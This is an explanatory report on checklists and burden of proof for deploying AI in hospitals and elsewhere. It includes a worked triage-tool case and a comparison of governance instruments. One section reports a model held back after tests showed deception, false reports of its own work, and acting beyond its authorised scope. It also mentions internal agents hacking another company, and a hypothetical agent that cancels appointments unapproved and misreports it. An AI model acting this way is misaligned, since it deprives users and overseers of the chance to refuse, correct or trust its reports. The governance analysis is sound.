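The trial is worth the delay unless the hospital is more than about 91% sure that the program works. This assumes that a bad program would run for the whole year. If staff would notice the problem and switch the program off within a month, it would cause only 2.5 harms, and deploying now would be better even if the hospital were only 70% sure. A hospital therefore needs less proof in advance if it monitors the program well and can easily stop using it, and more if the harms can't be noticed quickly or undone.

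Someone must also carry the burden of proof, meaning that the decision goes against them if the evidence is unclear. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which examines guidelines from Singapore, advises increasing automation only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. The word "clearly" puts the burden on those who want to automate. A response to Shneiderman in Issues in Science and Technology's *Maintaining Control Over AI* likewise calls for organisations to formally review systems that affect people's opportunities before deploying them. It makes sense to put the burden on the supplier and the deployer because they have the data, stand to gain, and expose other people to a risk that those people did not choose.

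The objection is that current practice never had to pass such a test. Hospitals have let tired nurses calculate insulin doses for decades without requiring proof that this was safe.

It is fairest for the burden of proof to grow with the number of people at risk and the severity of the harm. The deployer should need modest evidence to test a system on past records, more to try it on one ward, and strong evidence to use it throughout a hospital. Once the deployer has produced the evidence for a step, anyone who still wants to delay it should have to estimate how many people the delay will harm.

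### A triage tool in an emergency department

A hypothetical emergency department treats 60,000 patients a year. A triage nurse rates each patient's urgency on arrival. A supplier offers a tool that collects the patient's history and vital signs, fills in the record and produces its own urgency rating.

The tool can rate patients by itself or advise the nurse. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that automating the collection and analysis of information tends to cause fewer problems than automating the decision. It advises against full automation where workers must keep the skill to do the task manually. The paper tries its criteria on only three scientific tasks, none in a hospital, but the advice suits triage because nurses have to manage alone if the tool fails. The department decides that the nurse will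 rate each patient before seeing the tool's rating, and that the more urgent of the two ratings will count.

**Danger in expected use.** For six months, the tool rates patients without showing nurses its ratings. Senior doctors later judge that 1,500 of the patients needed urgent care. The nurses missed 150 of them and the tool missed 90, including 45 that the nurses also missed. Over a year, using the more urgent of the two ratings would cut missed patients from 300 to 90. Even if tired nurses came to copy the tool every time, they would miss no more than 180 a year, as long as it kept performing as it did in the trial. The tool would also wrongly raise about four patients a day to urgent. In a simulation of the busiest evening, this makes urgent patients wait about a minute longer, which the doctors consider tolerable.

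**Unforeseen situations.** The team tests the tool on records from a weekend when a contaminated street drug brought in 30 people with strange symptoms. The tool misses 12, throughout the weekend. The nurses had missed 6, hardly any of them after the first evening, because they talked to one another and worked out the pattern. Nurses who copied the tool would have lost that advantage, so the answer to this question is acceptable only while they keep using their own judgement.

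**Human control.** The answer to this question is bad because of the manager's staffing plan. Nurses have minutes to disagree with a rating, and the nurse in charge can switch the tool off. But triage takes a nurse 6 minutes without the tool and 4 minutes with it. At peak times 14 patients arrive each hour, so the department now needs two triage nurses, and the manager plans to keep only one once the tool is running. If the tool then failed, that nurse could see only 10 patients an hour, and after three hours 12 people would be waiting to be assessed.

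The answer to the skill loss question is also bad. Nurses will practise rating patients every day, but the tool will ask the questions for them, so they may get worse at taking a history, and new nurses may never learn how.

The department looks for a safeguard for each bad answer. Under a veto rule, one bad answer would be enough to reject the tool, and nurses would go on missing about 210 urgent patients a year whom the tool would catch. If the department only weighed the good answers against the bad, it would approve the tool along with the staffing cut.

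Practice is the harder one. The model behind *The enrichment paradox* predicts that people keep most of their ability if they do 20% of tasks without AI, but the Polish endoscopists seemed to get worse even though they worked without AI far more often than that. Turning the tool off for a fifth of shifts would also mean missing about 42 more urgent patients a year. On those shifts, the department therefore has nurses take the history and rate each patient unaided, while the tool works from the nurse's notes and shows its rating only if it is more urgent than the nurse's. This keeps most of the protection against missing urgent patients and takes 2 extra minutes per patient.

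The department decides to deploy the tool within limits from 1 March 2027, on these written conditions:

| Condition | What the department commits to |
|---|---|
| Limits of use | Adults with complete vital signs only, which the software enforces. The nurse in charge switches the tool off during a major incident or when several patients arrive with the same unexplained symptoms. |
| Fallback | Nurses rate patients alone, on paper if the network is down. The department rehearses this every three months without warning. |
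| Staffing | At peak times a second nurse trained in triage works close enough to join within 15 minutes. On unaided shifts, both nurses work at triage. |
| Unaided practice | One shift in five for every triage nurse. New nurses work unaided for their first three months. |
| Review | On 1 September 2027, or within two days of a trigger. |

The triggers are a change to the supplier's model, serious harm to a patient whom both the nurse and the tool rated too low, and a quarter in which nurses' own ratings miss more than 13% of urgent patients. They missed 10% in the trial. With about 750 urgent patients a quarter, chance alone would push the figure above 13% less than once in 100 quarters, so the department would have good reason to think something had changed.

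A trigger doesn't have to be an injury. According to *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, Waymo paused its motorway service there and in other cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no construction-site crashes in Phoenix. The department could likewise review the tool after a near miss that a nurse happened to catch.

The head of nursing can suspend the tool at any time, and the manager who bought it cannot overrule her. If nobody has signed the review by 1 October, a month after it is due, the tool switches off. Without it, nurses would miss about four more urgent patients a week, so the department schedules the review before the launch.

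## How organisations use such checklists

The emergency department wrote its own conditions for the triage tool, but most organisations would start from an existing document, such as a government questionnaire or a professional society's recommendations. Before relying on one, they should find out who answers the questions, when, on what evidence, and what happens after a bad answer, because a checklist can contain all the right questions and still fail to stop any project.

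### Guardrails that require proof

The guardrails of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) are 11 recommendations. Four apply to all AI systems and seven only to safety-critical ones, such as those in hospitals, aircraft and power stations. HFES wrote them as proposed rules rather than a form to fill in, and many of the duties would fall on the developer.

Recommendation 7 would require proof that operators can notice when the AI is performing badly and safely take control in the time available. HFES count the time people need to decide, act and recover from the inattention that automation produces. Suppose an alert nurse needs 4 minutes to take over from a faulty insulin pump, but a nurse who hasn't thought about the pump all night needs 7. If the patient could come to harm after 6 minutes, the pump would fail the requirement, even though it would pass in a demonstration with an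 alert nurse.

Under Recommendation 9, any system that could cause harm must return to a safe state when it does not perform properly for the situation. HFES also wants systems to take fewer risks when they are uncertain. A maker would therefore need both an operator who can take over and a safe automatic response. Uber's test car in Tempe had a safety driver but no safe automatic response.

A bad answer would most clearly stop a project under Recommendation 11, because a system that works without supervision would have to pass certification before anyone could use it in a safety-critical setting. HFES do not say who would run the certification, or who would judge the demonstration they require for supervised systems. A hospital could fill the gap by writing a contract that makes the purchase depend on a takeover test with its own nurses.

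The HFES introduction mentions skill loss among the possible long-term effects of AI, but none of the 11 recommendations deals with it. Recommendation 10 calls for training, and for more after every software update, but this training covers how the AI behaves and its limits, not how to do the work without it. No guardrail explicitly calls for repeating the takeover test after launch, when skills may have faded.

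### A self-assessment that ends in advice

The European expert group that named seven requirements for trustworthy AI also produced a questionnaire based on them, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). A team answers questions about its own system online, and later questions depend on earlier answers. For each requirement, the team rates itself from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"). The tool then draws a diagram of the scores and lists recommendations, but no answer requires the team to stop the project.

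*ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) describes how the ALTAI tool was used by three teams in SHAPES, a European project that tests technology for people over 60. One team was testing a smart mirror with fall sensors for people whose memory is declining. Another had a camera system that follows rehabilitation exercises at home, and the third had devices that monitor people with chronic diseases while they travel. The leader of each pilot answered for the team, and the researchers then discussed the results with the people who had built and run that pilot.

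These partners found ALTAI easy to fill in but had trouble using the results. The recommendations were long, repetitive and hard to understand, with 43 on fairness alone, and the partners could not tell from the scores what to improve. They also criticised the tool for ignoring how risky each system was. The smart-mirror team received advice about what could happen if its system malfunctioned. Like the other two teams, it also received advice to reduce its environmental impact and enter competitions on that subject, and the tool's weighting did not mark a missed fall as more urgent.

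Even the main result is hard to interpret. Rajamäki and colleagues report that the pilots scored highest on transparency and lowest on technical robustness and safety, but also that a high score goes with a high number of recommendations. The pilots received only five recommendations on safety, all for the smart mirror. If a high score means there is more to fix, the low safety score could be a good result. ALTAI's developers have not published how the answers produce the scores, so the teams could not check whether it was.

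The partners wrote a replacement list that they considered easier to use, though it still has 50 items. It covers misuse, excessive trust, users' control over the system, and retraining to counter the loss of skills. They also thought an independent assessor would be useful, and noted that suppliers are hard to persuade to act on the findings when no regulation requires it. The study covered only three pilots, with one person answering for each, so it shows what can go wrong with ALTAI but cannot establish how often ALTAI improves a system.

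### Answers that tell a team to stop

A proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, goes further. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, wrote it for the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights. The project team begins in the design phase with a preliminary risk analysis, and some answers produce the word "STOP" and advice to reconsider the project:

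- The system has no legal basis.
- It is on the EU's list of prohibited systems.
- It is highly automated and could harm people, but the team has planned no means of human control.
- People whom it could harm cannot opt out and deal with a person instead.
- Those people would not know about the interaction beforehand or could not give informed consent.

For several of these questions, answering "unsure" also means the team must stop. This puts the burden of proof on the team, because it cannot proceed by admitting that it hasn't investigated.

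A team that receives a stop can still choose to continue the questionnaire. The form also accepts intentions as answers, so a team that says it will include a means of human control receives no warning, even if nobody could use the control in time. A team with no plans to train staff to recognise unusual situations and system failures receives a warning of a major risk but no stop. The team provides evidence later, when it builds an assurance case, a structured argument that supports each claim about the system with proof.

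The risk analysis also gives each possible harm a number:

risk = gravity of the harm + number of people affected + likelihood

Gravity and likelihood each score from 1 to 4. The number of people adds between 0.5 (up to 10,000 people) and 2 (more than a million). A total of up to 5 is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. Leslie and colleagues add the scores, although risk analysts usually multiply severity by probability. They add because each step on scales like these stands roughly for a multiplication. They also deliberately give severity extra weight.

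An insulin pump that could kill a patient, and that a hospital uses on fewer than 10,000 people, scores 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5, a moderate risk, if the team considers a death unlikely. If the team considers a death possible, the score is 6.5, a high risk. The team judges the likelihood itself, so an optimistic team can lower the category without new evidence. The categories are also easy to get wrong. Leslie and colleagues call a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people high risk, but it scores 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate on their own scale. Even a very high score leads only to consultation with experts and affected people about whether the team can make the risk tolerable.

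In November 2024 the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted a shorter methodology developed from this work. It keeps the analysis of risks in context, the involvement of affected people and the impact assessment, but replaces the assurance case with a plan for reducing the harms. The methodology is not legally binding.

### Government and aviation instruments

Under NIST's voluntary risk framework in the United States, managers decide whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. If they decide it should not proceed, the project ends. The organisation chooses the evidence for this decision and does not have to show it to anyone outside. The framework also covers responding to previously unknown risks, switching a system off, and checking operators' proficiency.

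Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. They answer questions about matters such as people's rights, health and economic interests, and the score places the system in one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as more outside review and human involvement. A high score therefore usually adds conditions instead of stopping the project. Departments also publish the results, so outsiders can challenge an answer.

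Australian government agencies work from a technical standard by the Digital Transformation Agency. Its *Statement 10*, on human-centred design, requires agencies to define when a person supervises the system, when the system hands over control, and how authorised staff can override it or take over. Agencies must also identify situations in which a supervisor might become disengaged, and design the system to regain that person's attention. This addresses Bainbridge's observation that people are bad at monitoring automated systems. Agencies "should" involve users in the design process, but this is not compulsory. The statement has no criterion on keeping skills, and it does not say who would stop a project that fails a compulsory criterion.

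The Norwegian Directorate of Health offers guidance to organisations that introduce AI systems, such as hospitals and municipalities. It advises them to involve health workers in the purchase and to assess beforehand how the system will change their work. On skill loss, the directorate states that organisations must maintain the competence of health professionals who use AI over time, a duty it bases on existing regulations on management and quality. It suggests doing this through routines that reduce automation bias. These help only in part, because a nurse could carefully check every dose that the pump suggests and still forget how to calculate one unaided.

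The directorate also recommends planning for "unanticipated situations", but most managers could anticipate its examples, which are temporary downtime and the cost of running an old system alongside the new one. A hospital could follow this advice and still not know how its program would perform on the evening of a drug recall.

Aviation has a much more detailed checklist. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) lists 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness. Kirwan, who works at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, does not want to wait for experience with AI to accumulate, because the last radical change in cockpits, the introduction of electronic displays, at first led to a series of accidents in which automation played a part.

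Three design teams applied the requirements to prototypes that pilots and controllers could try in simulations. The first prototype helps a lone pilot recover from a sudden shock by pointing out which instruments to look at. Such a shock typically disrupts thinking for about 20 seconds. The second helps a crew choose another airport when the weather worsens. The third does repetitive work for an air traffic controller and can take some actions unless the controller vetoes them. The controller has real control only if the veto period is long enough to notice and understand the action.

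According to Kirwan, the design teams found the requirements acceptable, and the requirements worked at different stages of design and levels of automation. They are meant to improve a design while changes are still cheap, so a bad answer leads to redesign. Kirwan also includes staff competence and well-being, on the grounds that they affect whether people can detect the AI's errors. None of the prototypes was in service, so the early trials do not show whether the requirements prevent accidents.

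### When the EU AI Act's duties begin

Under the AI Act, some bad answers to these questions will keep a system off the EU market, because providers may not put a high-risk system on that market unless it meets the Act's requirements. These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July.

The European Commission now gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the EU AI Act's rules start to apply to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education and credit assessment. The last main stage follows on 2 August 2028, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that this stage covers AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices,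 machinery and toys.

The delay happened because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not count on another extension.

Systems that reach the market before the relevant date are subject to the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although separate provisions cover systems for public authorities. Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients. The emergency department in the previous section would start using its tool on 1 March 2027, nine months before the duties begin. If the department belonged to a private hospital in the EU, the hospital might use the tool for years without those duties applying, and it would have to obtain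 the evidence through its contract with the supplier.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned some uses of AI outright, including social scoring and, with some exceptions, emotion recognition at work. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These bans will rarely decide the outcome of a screening, because they apply to particular uses of AI regardless of whether staff could take over or still have the skill to do so.

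### Is skill loss the missing question?

The table shows how far each instrument covers the four screening questions, and what follows from a bad answer.

| Instrument | Danger in expected use | Unknown situations | Human control | Skill loss | Effect of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFES guardrails | Yes | Yes, through a safe state | Yes, with proof | Only in the introduction | None unless a regulator or buyer adopts them |
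| ALTAI | Yes | Partly, through system failures | Yes | Yes | Recommendations |
| Turing Institute proposal | Yes | Partly, through staff training | Yes | No heading for it | Some answers say stop |
| NIST framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Operators' proficiency | Managers may decline |
| Australia's Statement 10 | Mostly left to the next statement | Partly, through handover conditions | Yes | No | Not stated |
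| Norwegian guidance | Yes, through automation bias | Mainly downtime | Partly | Yes | Not stated |
| Aviation requirements | Yes | Partly | Yes | Staff competence | Redesign |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes | Yes, as unexpected behaviour | Yes | Competent overseers | No access to the market, once the duties apply |

Skill loss is the question most often missing. Three of the eight instruments have no requirement for it, while all eight cover each of the other questions at least partly. The eight are prominent instruments rather than a random sample, so the proportion might differ elsewhere. Of the five that cover skill loss, three deal with competence in general, so a hospital could satisfy them with a course on how to operate the pump. The other two, ALTAI and the Norwegian guidance, address the effect of AI on people's existing skills, but neither requires a test of those skills before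 the system arrives.

One likely reason is that most of these instruments are for use before or during development, when a team can test a stop button but has no skill loss to measure. Another may be that five of the eight are wholly or mainly for those who design and build systems, and a supplier cannot decide how often a hospital's nurses practise. Norway's guidance, the one instrument written specifically for deployers, has the clearest duty on skill.

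Several instruments cover unknown situations only through narrower topics such as downtime or training. An organisation that adopts one of these instruments should therefore at least add its own test of the fallback under load and its own measurement of staff skill before launch.

### How often do bad answers stop a project?

Nobody appears to publish a count of the projects that such checklists have stopped. The SHAPES study reports scores and recommendations, and Kirwan's trials concern design changes, but neither was designed to measure this.

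Guidance for developers treats abandoning a tool as a normal outcome. Chew and Ngiam (2026) combined 30 sets of guidance on AI in health care into one framework in *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)*. Their reasons to abandon a tool include unethical conduct, a better alternative, a plan that isn't feasible, users who won't accept the tool, a poor fit with the institution and lack of money. The list does not mention staff who cannot take over from the tool or who would lose an essential skill, although a team could count either as an ethical problem. They also want people to be able to roll back or deactivate the model after deployment, so a decision to proceed need not be final.

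A count of stopped projects would be hard to interpret. If a hospital screens 100 projects and rejects 2, the screening might be too lenient, or teams might have dropped their worst ideas because they knew they would be screened. To tell the difference, researchers would need to follow projects from the first proposal, including those that never reached screening. They would also need to know whether the 98 approved systems caused harm.

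Examples of redesigns are easier to find. Yocco (2026), in *Should You Actually Add AI To That?*, describes a large health insurer whose AI feature wrote complete decisions on customers' appeals. It worked as specified, but many of the specialists who handled appeals stopped using it, and those who continued took longer over each case than colleagues who ignored it. A short evaluation with the specialists found that this was because reading a decision carefully enough to sign it took about as long as writing one, and they also had to look for mistakes they would never have made themselves.

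The insurer kept the same technology and changed its task. The new version finds the relevant policy rules and earlier decisions, and the specialist writes the decision. Review time fell, and the specialists kept practising the skill they needed for checking. Yocco does not name the insurer or give figures, so this is an illustration more than evidence. It suggests that a small test with real users can find a problem that a questionnaire for the development team would miss, since the developers had built what they intended.

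### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI scrapped the release of its own model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which assess whether a system does what people intend.

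In the tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times did not accurately report what it had or hadn't done. It also had problems with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

The decision depended mainly on human control. A user who receives a false report may not notice that anything needs correcting, and a model that acts without permission gives the user no chance to refuse. If the hospital's booking agent had both faults, it might cancel 400 appointments without approval and then report that it had removed 20 duplicates. The clerk would see no reason to press the stop button. The unsafe use of outside tools also raises the question of danger in expected use. Nothing in the reports suggests that skill loss played any part.

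In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its assigned task and having it keep working when it meets an obstacle. An agent that asks before every step is safe but nearly useless. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, and was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI in effect treated the model's faults as a veto on its release, despite those gains.

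OpenAI's staff answered the question using internal tests, only days or weeks before the planned launch. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The reports give no scores, so outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short or whether another company would have released it. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after hundreds of its internal agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test earlier that summer. Mint calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety, so it is poor evidence of what companies normally do.

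Many of the publicly known incidents that summer involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release, so a screening just before public launch would not have covered them. Developers therefore need to ask the four questions before their own staff use a model, as well as before customers do.

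## Where checklists fall short

One of five objections to checklists like the four questions is that the people behind a project may be the ones who screen it. OpenAI's own staff decided whether GPT-6.1 Astra was good enough to release, and they held it back, but organisations that leave screening to a project's own team can't count on that result.

### The people who answer usually want to deploy

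The objection has three premises. First, the questions call for judgement, because nobody can look up how many wrong answers patients will catch. Second, the people who know enough to judge are usually the ones who built or chose the system. Third, those people gain if the project goes ahead, because they have deadlines to meet and reputations to protect. If they settle doubtful points in their own favour, they will approve systems that a neutral person would reject.

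A slight lean is enough when a team multiplies several estimates. The hospital group reached its figure of 40 harms a year by multiplying the rates of wrong answers, missed errors and resulting harm. A hopeful team might put each rate 30% lower:

200,000 × 0.007 × 0.28 × 0.035 ≈ 14 harms a year

The program would then pass under a ceiling of 20. Each figure would look reasonable to a colleague, and nobody would have lied.

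Interviews with people who build AI systems support the premise about incentives, although they mostly concern fairness. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 16 of 26 practitioners put functional features ahead of fairness, and 5 gave fairness equal or greater weight. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. One said the job rewarded speed, and others feared that raising concerns would hurt their careers. The incentive to neglect physical danger may be weaker, since a company has more reason to fear a lawsuit over an injury than a complaint about unequal service.

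The same interviews suggest that a checklist can help people who have doubts. One participant said that without a formal checkpoint, the only way to object was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Others wanted something like the "big red button" in software security, which anyone could press without becoming known as a troublemaker. A screening with a fixed date and a stated right to object could provide this, as long as managers support those who object.

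An organisation can also bring in a reviewer who gains nothing from the launch. The reviewer still depends on the team for information. A consultant who hopes for more work also has a conflict of interest, so somebody other than the project manager should choose and pay the reviewer. Publishing the answers gives teams another reason to be honest, because outsiders can later compare a forecast of 14 harms with the 40 that occurred. But people who expect critics to read their answers may write vaguely, so a published form should ask for numbers.

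Legal liability changes the incentives directly by making the organisation pay for harm. It works best when a victim can identify the cause, as in the Florida case against Tesla. It works badly for skill loss, because if a nurse can no longer calculate a dose and a patient is harmed as a result five years after the hospital bought the pumps, the patient's lawyer will struggle to trace the injury to that purchase.

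### Two careful teams can disagree

The question about human control sets no limit on how many people may take over too late, so two hospitals could agree on every fact and still answer it differently. Suppose both test the same insulin pump and find that half their nurses take over within 4 minutes and that one in ten needs more than 6, by which time a patient could come to harm. One hospital concludes that its nurses have control, because the typical nurse has 2 minutes to spare. The other concludes that they don't, because one in ten would be too late. The checklist also sets no thresholds for "dangerous" and "essential".

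The four questions are called "human-centred", but people use that term in different ways. Wilkens, Lupp and Langholf (2023), in *Configurations of human-centered AI at work*, reviewed 101 articles and found eight criteria for it, including explainability, preventing job losses and protecting workers' health. Engineers tend to mean technology that makes up for workers' weaknesses, while psychologists tend to mean jobs that support workers' authority and well-being. A pump that takes over calculations from tired nurses could therefore meet the engineers' definition but not the psychologists'. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* similarly criticises writers who appeal to "the human" without examining what they mean by it.

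The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest goes further in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2026) and argues that AI is necessarily human-centred. Guest defines AI as a relationship in which a device appears to do some of people's cognitive work. By this definition, an abacus, an alarm clock and a chatbot are all AI. People are part of every such relationship, as users, programmers, or poorly paid workers who refine a chatbot's output out of sight. If so, the label "human-centred" cannot separate good systems from bad ones. Guest instead asks how the device affects people's own abilities, and distinguishes three relationships.

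| Relationship | Effect on people's own ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement (beneficial) | They gain a skill | Someone learns to use an abacus and gets better at mental arithmetic |
| Replacement (neutral) | It stays the same | An adult who can already add uses a calculator |
| Displacement (harmful) | They lose the skill or never learn it | A child uses a calculator before learning to add |

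A calculator appears in two of the rows, which is a good reason to screen each use of a device rather than the device itself. But the three relationships have no thresholds either. Guest classes the adult's calculator as replacement in a table but as probable enhancement in the text. In a footnote, Guest accepts that long division may fade but says people tolerate this. Somebody still has to decide which losses to tolerate, because the word "essential" doesn't settle that.

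Guest also classes image generators, companion chatbots and language models that write essays as always displacement. This is hard to reconcile with the calculator, whose effect depends on who uses it and when. A chatbot's effect can vary too. The Turkish pupils who used a version of a chatbot that gave hints largely avoided the loss of skill, though they were practising mathematics rather than asking for finished essays.

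Broad frameworks also give developers little practical help. *tachAId* (Bauroth, Rath-Manakidis and colleagues, 2024) cites two groups of researchers who argue that general frameworks may inspire developers but don't help them build human-centred AI. Bauroth and colleagues were presenting their own, more detailed guide, so they had a reason to criticise existing ones. But practitioners have reported similar trouble. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues asked 13 practitioners to adapt a general fairness checklist to their own work. One loved an item about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to ask what they were supposed to do about it.

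The checklist from the 2020 study deliberately has no numerical thresholds, because some participants warned that teams would game them. For example, a hospital that must show its nurses can take over from the AI system within 6 minutes could run the test at two in the afternoon with nurses who know it is coming. The hospital should therefore set the test conditions along with the threshold, and let somebody outside the project choose which night to run it.

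Two hospitals may still reasonably choose different thresholds, since tolerable risk depends partly on values. But once they write the thresholds down, patients and regulators can see that the hospitals disagree about how often a nurse may arrive late.

### Models with no fixed use

A team can judge danger in expected use only if it knows what uses to expect. The maker of an insulin pump can list them, but the maker of a general-purpose language model cannot, because people use it for almost anything. The supplier may also change the model after a customer has approved it, and the customer's test results are then for the old version. According to this objection, nobody can screen such a model once and for all.

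A hospital can screen a chatbot for each use it intends to allow, rather than for every possible use. Translating a leaflet about visiting hours and calculating a child's dose have different hazards, even if the same chatbot does both. The hospital can repeat the screening after an update or an incident.

Repeating the screening after every update can take a lot of work. Suppose hospital staff use one chatbot for 40 purposes and the supplier updates it four times a year. If screening one use takes two working days, screening all of them after every update would take 320 days a year, more than one person's full-time job. If only five of the uses could do serious harm, screening just those after every update would take 40 days a year. For the other 35, the hospital could run a fixed set of test questions after each update and screen a use again only if the answers have changed noticeably. The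 hospital would also need the supplier to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available during the tests, and it could require both in the contract.

Staff will also invent new uses without telling anyone. A hospital that punishes unapproved use will hear about fewer of them, so reporting a new use should be quick and free of blame. The hospital should also be wary of copying an old screening for a new use that looks similar. Madaio, Chen and colleagues describe a team that adapted one dataset's documentation template for another dataset it thought was similar. The original template lacked sections that turned out to matter a great deal for the second dataset, and the adapted version left them out too.

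There is little evidence that organisations repeat their checks. Participants in the 2020 study usually said that their teams monitored speed, revenue and the number of users after launch, but not fairness, even if they had assessed it beforehand. In the 2024 study, nearly all participants described uncertainty about who was responsible for adapting the checklist, and many didn't know who should decide whether an item was complete. A hospital that wants repeat screenings should therefore assign them to a named person and set aside time for the work.

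Examining the model itself is still useful when each use is screened. A model that produces false reports of its own work is a problem in nearly every use, and only the developer can correct the fault for all customers at once. The developer should look for such faults before release, while the hospital judges whether the model suits a particular ward.

### Harms that add up across systems

A hospital can screen every system carefully and still end up too dependent on machines. Suppose nurses get six new tools over several years, for jobs such as calculating doses, writing notes and spotting infections. Each tool removes 10% of the remaining occasions when nurses have to work something out themselves. Each reduction might look acceptable, but together they leave nurses with about 53% (0.9⁶) of their original practice.

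The same thing can happen across employers. Ten hospitals might buy the same insulin pump, and each might plan to call in eight nurses from the local agency, which has 20, if its pumps fail. Any one of these plans would work if only that hospital's pumps failed, but if a faulty update stopped the pumps in all ten, the hospitals would need 80 nurses. No hospital's screening would reveal this, because each plan is sound by itself.

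The objection is logically strong, but there is little evidence of how large the problem is. *The Centaur and the Minotaur*, a 2026 discussion paper by Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew for Britain's Design Council, warns that junior designers are losing the early work through which they develop judgement, and that designs are becoming more alike because AI tools share centralised training data. It cites an experiment in which designers who used AI-generated images had fewer, less varied and less original ideas. The experiment supports the concern about sameness but doesn't measure changes across the profession, and the paper gives no figures for the loss of junior work.

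A hospital can deal with the part of the problem that arises within the hospital. It can keep a list of all its AI systems and ask the four questions about the whole list once a year, especially how much unaided practice each group of staff still gets and which systems would fail together.

A hospital can do much less about other employers. Skilled nurses benefit every hospital in the region, but the one that pays for their training may lose them to a neighbour that didn't. Each hospital therefore has a reason to spend too little on practice, even if all of them would be better off if everyone paid. A professional body could change this by requiring nurses to pass a test of unaided skill to keep their licences. If one hospital refused the pump, it would not help much, because the other nine would still depend on it.

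Somebody also has to look at all the hospitals together. Banking regulators do something similar when they test whether many large banks could survive the same imagined economic shock. A health regulator could ask all ten hospitals what they would do if their pumps stopped on the same night, and would find that their plans all relied on the same 20 nurses.

### When ticking boxes replaces thinking

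A manager can count the completed items on a form but cannot easily measure the thought that went into them. Busy people tend to produce what their managers count, so over time a team may keep completing the form but stop having the discussions it was meant to prompt. Ramalingam and colleagues describe a version of this in design, where teams produce customer journey maps and cards describing imaginary users. These can make a project feel human-centred even if nobody asks whose needs it really serves.

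The evidence on checklists is much better in surgery than in AI, because researchers can count deaths and complications before and after hospitals adopt one. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist is meant to improve communication in the operating team and make care more consistent. Haynes and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009). Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8% of 3,955 after it, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

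Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 109,341 patients before the change with 106,360 afterwards. Deaths fell by 8.5%, which was not statistically significant. With so many patients, a fall of nearly half would have shown up clearly.

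Other results fall between these two or are harder to interpret. The table adds studies covered by *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, and by *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, which reports its own results and summarises other studies.

| Patients | Change with the checklist |
|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in eight countries | Deaths 1.5% to 0.8% |
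| Ontario | Deaths 8.5% lower, not significant |
| Orthopaedic patients in the UK | Complications 8.5% to 7.6%, not significant |
| Several kinds of surgery in the US | Deaths 0.9% to 1.0%, not significant; infections after bowel surgery 24.1% to 11.5% |
| Australia | Deaths 23.3% lower |
| Italy | Deaths within 90 days 27% lower; no difference within 30 days |
| Heart surgery at one teaching hospital | Deaths 62% lower with use of the checklist |

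In the American study, infection rates changed significantly for only one of the seven kinds of surgery compared, bowel surgery, so that result may be partly due to chance. Other factors may partly explain the heart surgery result. Teams that complete a checklist may be more careful in other ways, and an emergency may leave no time for the checklist while also making death more likely.

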